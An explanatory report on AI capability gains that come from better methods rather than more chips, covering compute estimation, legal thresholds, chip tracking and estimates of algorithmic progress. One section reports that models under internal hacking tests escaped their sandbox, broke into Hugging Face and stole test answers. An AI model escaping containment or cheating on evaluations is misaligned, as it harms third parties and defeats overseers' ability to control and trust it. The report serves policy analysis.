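# Detecting AI capability jumps that happen without new hardware

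## What a capability jump on fixed hardware is

A capability jump on fixed hardware is a sharp improvement in what AI systems can do that comes from better methods, without a larger training run or more chips. These jumps matter mostly to people who write or enforce rules for AI. Many of those rules, and many proposals for monitoring AI from outside, rely on counting the computation used to train a model or the chips a company has, which are much easier to measure than ability. But a company that finds a better way to train or run its models can make them much more capable without increasing either count.

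### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. Developers build it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network predicts each next token across trillions of tokens of text and other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction error. The pretraining loss, which researchers also report as log-perplexity, is the average error on text that the developer held back from training, so lower is better. This stage produces the base model.

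Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. When training ends, the parameters stop changing. The computing the model then uses to produce an answer or carry out a task is called inference compute.

### Counting the computing

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations that a developer used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law, such as the EU's AI Act, imposes requirements on a model or its developer.

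Developers often keep the total to themselves, so outsiders estimate it. The usual shortcut, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out, starts from a single token. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models and chips.) As the token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working back through the network to correct the parameters costs about twice as much, another 4. So for a model with P parameters and D training tokens,

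C ≈ 6 × P × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in Meta's paper, according to Epoch's table of *Compute-intensive models*. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, P should include only the active parameters.

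The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved in practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. In one of their worked examples, a language model used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The guidelines call for accuracy within 30%.

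Training compute measures the computation used to train a model, which depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. The same guidelines list a model with 600 million parameters that took about 1.7 times as much computing as one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens. Neither formula includes a term for how well the trained model performs.

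### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress is any gain in capability that does not come from more computing. It includes better algorithms, data, post-training, and tools, as well as better ways of using inference. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it about as broadly. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI uses the term more narrowly, mostly to mean improvements in training, and warns that the common name "algorithmic progress" may mislead because much of the gain could come from better data.

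To put a number on it, researchers ask how much computing the improvement saved. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets per unit of training compute. By the convention that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use, one method is twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. Multiplying the physical compute C by the efficiency gain A since some reference date gives effective compute:

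E = C × A

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and we take its methods at that time as the reference, so A = 1 and E = 10²⁵. It later trains another model with the same compute but methods ten times as efficient. C is still 10²⁵, but E is now 10²⁶, so the company would have needed ten times the compute to get the new model with the old methods. If a single technique produced the whole improvement, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. The company could instead use the new methods to rebuild the old model with 10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator's records would then show training compute falling while capability stayed the same.

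Where does A come from in practice? Ho and colleagues begin with a scaling law, an equation fitted to past models in which loss falls as P and D grow. They then suppose that better methods make each parameter and each token go further as the years pass:

P_eff = P × e^(g·t) and D_eff = D × e^(h·t)

Here t is the time since the reference year, and g and h are the rates of improvement. Using effective parameters and effective tokens in 6 × P × D multiplies the physical compute by A = e^((g+h)·t). If new methods double a model's effective parameters and multiply its effective tokens by five, A is 10.

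The idea predates today's chatbots. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compared training a 2018 model with scaling up a 2012 model to match its capabilities. It estimated that hardware and algorithms together increased the effective compute of the largest experiments by a factor of 7.5 million over those six years.

A single multiplier leaves a lot out, though. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that saves a factor of two on a tiny network and a factor of ten on an enormous one, so no single value of A describes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the measured rate of progress also depends heavily on which older algorithm researchers use for comparison.

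A more awkward problem for detecting jumps is that effective compute does not distinguish between reaching existing abilities with less compute and reaching new ones. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI's Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That counts as a gain of thirtyfold or more, but DistilBERT could do nothing the original could not. A thirtyfold gain at the frontier could produce new abilities.

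### Three ways it can happen

The plainest case is a new model that took no more computing to train than the last one. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is probably an example. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, yet it did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Better post-training made this possible. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training. Developers then began using post-training to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training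 could now spend $20 million and $2 million. These are round numbers from outside the company, and the size of the reduction varies with the benchmark.

A developer can also improve the same base model after pretraining. Nearly all of the 6 × P × D figure is then already in the records, and further post-training may add only about 1%. Post-training will not stay this small at every scale. Epoch AI quotes one estimate that developers multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, post-training would match pretraining after two such increases, and the extra work would be easy to see in a count of training compute.

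Capability can also jump when people find better ways to run a finished model without changing it. They can let it reason for longer, have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or connect it to a search engine or a program that checks its work. None of this changes training compute. The equation E = C × A fits this case badly because C leaves out inference. The gain can be expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute, but it may require extra compute for every answer. Using more inference occupies chips that could be doing something else, while using the same amount more cleverly requires no extra chips.

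Releases combine these changes. A reasoning model differs from its predecessor in post-training and also uses more inference compute, so comparing the two measures both changes together. Ho and colleagues exclude fine-tuning, prompting and search from their estimates and group them all as "post-training enhancements", although fine-tuning changes the model and prompting does not.

### A fixed training run is not a fixed stock of chips

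It is easy to mistake a model that needed no larger training run for one developed without more chips. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used more computing to develop GPT-5, counting experiments. The company's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The number of chips behind that spending has multiplied. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Roughly half of the 2025 capacity served users. The rest went to research and training, and at least in 2024, experiments used more of that share than final training runs did. A large stock of chips lets a lab try many ideas at large scale. Lee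 (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. By November 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The leading companies therefore offer no clean case of progress on a fixed stock of chips. Estimating how far software alone would have carried them requires separating the causes, and effective compute makes this harder because C covers only the final run and everything else ends up in A. Suppose a company's largest run stays at 10²⁵ FLOP for a year while A rises tenfold and its chip stock quadruples. Some of the tenfold gain may have come from having four times the capacity for experiments. The European Commission's counting rules similarly let developers leave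 out exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, so the official total omits the computing most likely to produce a jump.

Researchers disagree about what would happen if the supply of new chips stopped. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many efficiency gains appear only at larger scale, so realising them takes ever more computing. Ho takes that argument seriously but points out that capabilities rose over the year before he wrote "without much training compute growth". He thinks better data explains this more easily. The dispute may eventually be tested directly. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects the world's supply of chips to limit the top labs' growth within a few years, and notes that companies could still train new models on a fixed amount of computing.

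### When a gain counts as a jump

Software improves all the time, so a gain counts as a capability jump only if its size and speed stand out from the existing trend. Ho's best guess, with a wide range around it, is that training efficiency already rises about tenfold a year. If that is right, the tenfold gain in the worked example would stand out if it took a month, but not if it took a year.

The same reasoning applies to measures of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, a new leading model that arrives three months after the last one should score three or four points higher. If it scored 14 points higher, that would be a year's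 progress in three months. Some researchers prefer to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

After a single leap, progress can return to its old pace, or the pace itself can change. A trend break is a date after which a measure rises or falls at a clearly different rate. Reasoning models appear to mark a trend break. Epoch AI estimates that they gain 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The cause can't be determined from these rates alone, because larger training runs also raise the index. An observer needs to compare the capability trend with computing records before calling a change a jump on fixed hardware.

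Labs are in the best position to notice a jump first, because they can watch the loss during training and use a model inside the company before outsiders see it (internal deployment). Outside auditors depend on the access a lab gives them. Their results also depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do, and weak elicitation can miss a jump. Among regulators, the European Commission has powers to demand information from developers and to evaluate general-purpose models itself, starting on 2 August 2026 according to its guidelines. Developers that don't join the EU's code of practice can expect more of these information requests, including questions about changes they make to a model over its lifetime.

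## What training-compute records and chip tracking show

### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable AI models need a way to identify them, preferably before anyone uses them. Capability tests require a trained model, but a developer can estimate training compute earlier because it chooses the size of the network and the amount of data before the run starts. For a planned model with 300 billion active parameters (P) and 20 trillion training tokens (D), 6 × P × D gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, months before the model can be tested. After training, an auditor can compare the developer's figure with its chip-hours and cloud bills.

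Counting compute also avoids burdening small developers, because large training runs are expensive. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, more than a university or a typical startup can afford.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), and add that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But they defend compute only as a first filter. When a model crosses their threshold, a regulator examines it more closely, and what the developer has to do depends on that examination. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, likewise favoured combining compute with other measures.

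### What each law counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. These rules have applied since August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

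The Act's recitals explain how to read it. Under them, training compute includes the computing used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model). Generating that data requires running a model, so the total includes some inference, but not the computing a finished model uses to answer customers' questions.

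The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on models trained with more than that many operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. The order didn't specify which stages of training to count, and it set no threshold for inference compute. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

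California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or the computation used to run the model for customers. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained such a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

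New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses a 10²⁶ threshold and takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That clause addressed a real gap, as DistilBERT shows. Hochul signed the act with an agreement to bring it closer to California's. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

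These definitions can determine whether a law covers a model. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so California's law covers the model, though it wouldn't if only pretraining counted. If the developer then finds a way to make the same model solve much harder problems by reasoning ten times as long over each answer, the legal total doesn't change.

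### What chip tracking can observe

Export records show who bought advanced chips and where the seller shipped them, but they may not show who uses the chips if the buyer resells them or rents them out over the internet. Location checks can test whether a chip is still where its owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Satellite images, building permits and power connections help outsiders find large data centres and estimate how many chips they hold.

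A site drawing 300 megawatts, for example, has enough power for about 200,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. From above, the building would look much the same whether the company spent those days on one large training run, a thousand small experiments or answering customers. It would also look the same if a researcher found a training method that worked ten times as well. Records of what the chips are doing would narrow down the possibilities, but getting them requires access to the company or its cloud provider.

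Even determining whose compute it is takes some work, because some developers mostly rent from other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore separates the capacity a developer uses from the capacity it owns. Epoch AI also estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half. Tracking all the compute those labs use would therefore probably still miss most of the world's supply.

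Hardware records can set an upper limit on how much computation a company could have done in a given time. A company with 20,000 H100s needs about five months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so an inspector could reject its claim to have finished one in a week. For the leading labs, the limit is now too high to rule out much. At the end of 2025, the half of OpenAI's capacity that wasn't serving users could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in three or four days.

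### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Outsiders had long had little direct evidence of how the labs' training runs compared with legal compute thresholds. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many considerably less. These models included some that advanced the frontier of capability.

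*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports McCandlish's view that compute is a poorer guide to frontier progress than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. McCandlish says progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI development, but wants regulators to look as well at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

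This disclosure is consistent with an earlier one. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million would buy about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger. Some may have been, but more than a year and a half later most of its new releases were still under 10²⁶ FLOP.

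It matters whether the figure covers reinforcement learning, because developers have been expanding that stage quickly. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), reports McCandlish's clarification that post-training is included. Anthropic therefore didn't stay under the threshold by leaving out the stage that California's law adds. The clarification leaves open whether the total also includes the computing used to generate synthetic data, or to train a larger model from which a smaller one learned.

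McCandlish also did not publish a figure for each model. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so a statement about "most" releases could be true and still give a regulator little information about the strongest. The mention of models that advanced the frontier makes the statement more significant, but a model can lead at release and fall behind a larger one a few months later.

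Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, raised this doubt in reply to backslashN. Nesov reads the wording as consistent with Anthropic using more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train its Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5. On this reading, several Opus 4 models, and possibly Opus 5.0, used less. If that is right, the strongest Claude models still took the most compute and would still exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

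Nesov had previously guessed that training the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is at least three times too many if those models are among the ones McCandlish meant. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the hardware estimate from about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. Part of the gap may come from the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. California's definition does not adjust for this, so two companies could use identical chips for the same length of time and report totals that differ by a factor of two.

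McCandlish's statement also covers only released models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, charts how Anthropic's models had improved. The charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best that Anthropic had released. The statement gives no indication of how much computing these three models took, even though a new jump would appear in them first.

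### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

McCandlish connected the 10²⁶ line to a failure that had already happened. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online and then stole the test's answers from Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

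California decided that the hack didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish attributes the omission to relying on the compute threshold alone, according to IT之家.

That explanation may be incomplete. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a frontier model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Stealing the answers to a test might not qualify under either provision, however much compute the model had taken. Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, as Anthropic has recommended for large developers since June 2026, would bring more models under the law but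 wouldn't change the definition of an incident.

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the law that autumn. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited as one reason that AI agents had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its recommendations include wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing during training and development as well as at deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

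These proposals address more than the compute threshold. Standards for every developer would apply regardless of FLOP count, and testing during development could cover models that aren't on the market, like the two that attacked Hugging Face.

An earlier version of California's bill let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer as technology changed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators later removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law by regulation. They also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue requirement from $100 million to $500 million, according to the committee's later analysis. The final act requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

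### Whether compute still works as a filter

Critics of compute thresholds had predicted this problem. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She noted that Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion. Using the developers' published token counts, 6 × P × D gives about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so Llama took about a fifth of the compute. Hooker also pointed to methods that improve a model after training or while it runs, which a fixed compute threshold can miss.

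In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies according to features such as their annual spending on AI research and development, rather than regulating each model by its training run. The rules would then cover Anthropic whether its next model took 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and would also cover models it kept for internal use. But a small company could train or distil a dangerous model without spending enough to be covered.

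Heim and Koessler's defence addresses some of this. If compute is only a filter, catching harmless models matters little, because a closer examination can clear them. Missing a dangerous model is a much bigger problem, because nobody examines it at all. McCandlish's disclosure bears on this second error because it makes it hard to maintain that every frontier model of 2026 lies above 10²⁶. But it doesn't undermine the use of a lower line. The models in question would still have crossed the EU's 10²⁵ unless "considerably less" means a tenth or less.

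If a model falls below the EU's compute threshold, the Commission can still designate it on other grounds, including its performance on benchmarks, but only if it finds out about the model some other way. California's law has a larger gap, because Anthropic can be a large frontier developer on the basis of one big model and still release or use others that fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

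International proposals that depend on monitoring large clusters are more vulnerable to algorithmic progress. The commenter backslashN gives the example of Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances and inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a frontier model, 20,000 H100s could do it in five months. If better methods cut the requirement to 10²⁵ FLOP, 2,000 H100s could do it in the same time. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, and that a pause therefore couldn't last as long.

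Nesov was less alarmed, because what matters is the compute needed for the dangerous capabilities, not for a typical Claude release. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient. Rebuilding it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Both inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why a fixed compute threshold can't remain adequate for long. Another threefold efficiency gain, which an inspector couldn't detect by counting chips, would reduce the compute needed to rebuild Fable 5.0 to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

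The disclosure gives an upper limit for most of one company's models in one year, which is not enough to establish a sudden change. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2025 would take 10²⁵ in late 2026 through steady progress alone. A sudden jump could leave the same total in the compute records. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how fast efficiency normally improves and how reliable estimates of that rate are.

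## Estimates of software progress from past models and controlled training runs

Researchers estimate the normal pace of software progress either by fitting an equation to results from existing models or by training models with old and new methods and comparing the results. The first method can cover the largest models, but it leaves doubt about what caused each improvement. The second identifies the cause, but researchers have so far used it only on networks far smaller than any commercial model.

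### Fitting an equation to past models

Most later work starts from the estimate by Ho and colleagues. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. About 231 were usable because their developers had reported a date, parameter count, training set size and comparable score. The scores measure how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.

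Ho and colleagues put effective parameters and effective tokens into a scaling law from 2022:

L = L₀ + a / (P × e^(g·t))^α + b / (D × e^(h·t))^β

L is the loss, and L₀ is the part that no amount of training removes. The second term is the error from too small a network, and the third is the error from too little text. The exponents α and β set how fast each error shrinks. As before, g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and tokens. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once. The preferred version omits L₀, which could not be estimated reliably from the data.

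Efficiency grows at the combined rate g + h, so it doubles every ln 2 / (g + h) years. The best fit gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, which makes g + h about 0.99. Efficiency therefore multiplies by e^0.99, or 2.7, each year, which people usually round to "threefold a year". The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to multiplying by 6.3 to 1.8 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, gives almost the same range, two to six times a year, and cites a single 2024 study for it.

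That interval depends on the equation having the right form. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and when they pooled the ten best, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between 1.6 and 256 times. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, their central rate implies a total gain of about 22,000 times, but they did not directly observe a gain as large as 10,000 times in their data.

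Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a more basic problem. The equation treats efficiency as depending only on the date, which assumes that every lab has equally good methods in a given year. Labs actually differ a good deal. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 14% to 34% of the performance differences between models to company-specific methods, and only 3% to 10% to progress that all developers share.

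These differences matter because labs choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Suppose a lab with excellent methods stops at a modest amount of data because it is already ahead. The fit then pairs a good score with a small data set, which makes data look less useful than it is and pushes β down. The calculation of h divides a time trend by β, so a low β inflates the estimate of progress. Ho and colleagues' β is about 0.04, while experiments that hold the methods fixed put it at about 0.37. On that comparison alone, the estimated growth rate is about nine times too high. If this applied to the whole estimate, efficiency would be growing by 12% a year instead of 170%.

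Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass. Ho and colleagues had attributed the low β to the scale of the models in their data. The bias can go in either direction. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the fitted estimate was 93% when labs with better methods tended to use less data and 16.5% when they tended to use more. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, joint first author of the 2024 paper, has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

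### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

Later estimates are mostly higher. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the published range as 3 to 60 times a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today would take 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years at the lowest rate, or in less than 14 months at the highest.

Much of the spread in estimates comes from measuring different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls after a model first reaches it. Frontier progress is how much the most capable models improve, for a given amount of compute, because of better methods. Catch-up progress determines how soon a smaller company can copy an ability, while a jump to new abilities is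 frontier progress.

Catch-up is easier to measure, because it needs only release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, Scher found the models that successively set the record for reaching that score with the least training compute, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average of the lines gave 57-fold a year, which the paper's title rounds to 60.

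Two of Alibaba's Qwen models, released seven and a half months apart, illustrate the pattern. The later one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, but it took more compute to run because it wrote much longer answers. Scher's measure leaves out this extra inference compute, which offset some of the saving in training.

Unlike leaders, followers know that the goal is reachable, may know how someone reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Scher counts distilled models because anyone catching up will use distillation if they can. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the frontier and excludes distilled models, because the compute total for such a model omits the compute used to train its teacher.

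Their method was to combine 38 benchmarks into a single capability score S, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and relate it to training compute C:

S = k × ln C + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Models that one developer trained at different sizes with the same methods share the same b, so the slope of a line through them gives k, which was estimated at 0.168. Using this k to calculate b for every other model showed that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

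The weak point is the slope k, which comes from only twelve models in three families of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 slope gives an estimate of 4 times a year. The Llama 3.1 slope gives 20 times a year, because if compute adds less capability, better methods must account for more of the improvement. Across the three families, the plausible range is 1 to 50 times a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made a similar calculation from time horizons and got 3.5 times a year, using a slope from just two model families.

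Estimates of software progress also depend on how hard the chosen test target is. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains this effect in image recognition. If the target is easy, early systems can reach it with a bit more compute, so better methods look unimportant. If it is hard, the old methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute, so nearly all the progress is attributed to better methods. Even targets close to each other can give very different estimates. In Scher's data, the compute needed fell about 30,000-fold a year for a score of 45 and twofold a year for a score of 50.

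The line at 45 is steep partly because xAI's Grok 3, which took a great deal of compute, reached that score first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Scher points out that training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. A commenter on the post suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

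The commenter accepted this but still thought the estimate was too high, because developers increasingly train for benchmarks and newer models use more inference. Despite this disagreement, their forecasts for the year to September 2026 were fairly close. Scher predicted a twentyfold fall in the compute needed for a score of 65, and the commenter predicted about a thirteenfold fall.

Prices are a partial check on estimates of software progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of running open models at a fixed score on a set of difficult science questions fell 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), after adjustment for cheaper hardware. This is close to Ho and colleagues' rate for pretraining, but a model can also become cheaper to run for reasons unrelated to its training.

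### Retraining old and new recipes

An experimenter who sets the compute for every run avoids Whitfill's problem. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models, to sort techniques into two groups. The first group, compute-independent techniques, helps at every size. One example is layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Together, the compute-independent techniques they tested cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of up to 3.5, even in small models.

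Compute-dependent techniques help mainly in large models, but the evidence for them is more limited. Sanderson and colleagues trained only one, multi-query attention, which made the smaller model worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger. It is designed to save memory when a model runs, so training loss is a poor test of it. For the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, they relied on results in the original 2017 paper, which imply that it matched earlier translation systems with a twentieth to a fiftieth of the compute. They conclude that restricting chips would slow progress without stopping it.

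*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests the same idea more thoroughly. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT first changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, but the combined improvement was 7.9-fold.

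They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The gap between the two widened as the models got larger. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy loss target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending both curves to a typical 2023 budget of about 10²² FLOP gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage.

A second gain of this kind came from how developers divide their compute between a bigger network and more data. Influential advice from 2020 put most of any increase into the network, but researchers showed in 2022 that the two should grow equally. The two approaches perform about the same at small compute budgets, but at 2023 budgets the newer one was 3.7 times as efficient. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted add a factor of 2.6. In total, efficiency rose about 3,360-fold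 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two gains account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, efficiency rose only about 20-fold over the same period.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. Anson Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the budgets the researchers applied the result to. The experiments also did not vary the training data.

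In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) varied both the model recipe and the training data. They took one published recipe and one public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the data sets range from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to carefully filtered scrapes of the whole web. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

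Over six years, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding a model effect and a data effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplied together, the gains come to a factor of 44, or about 1.9 per year.

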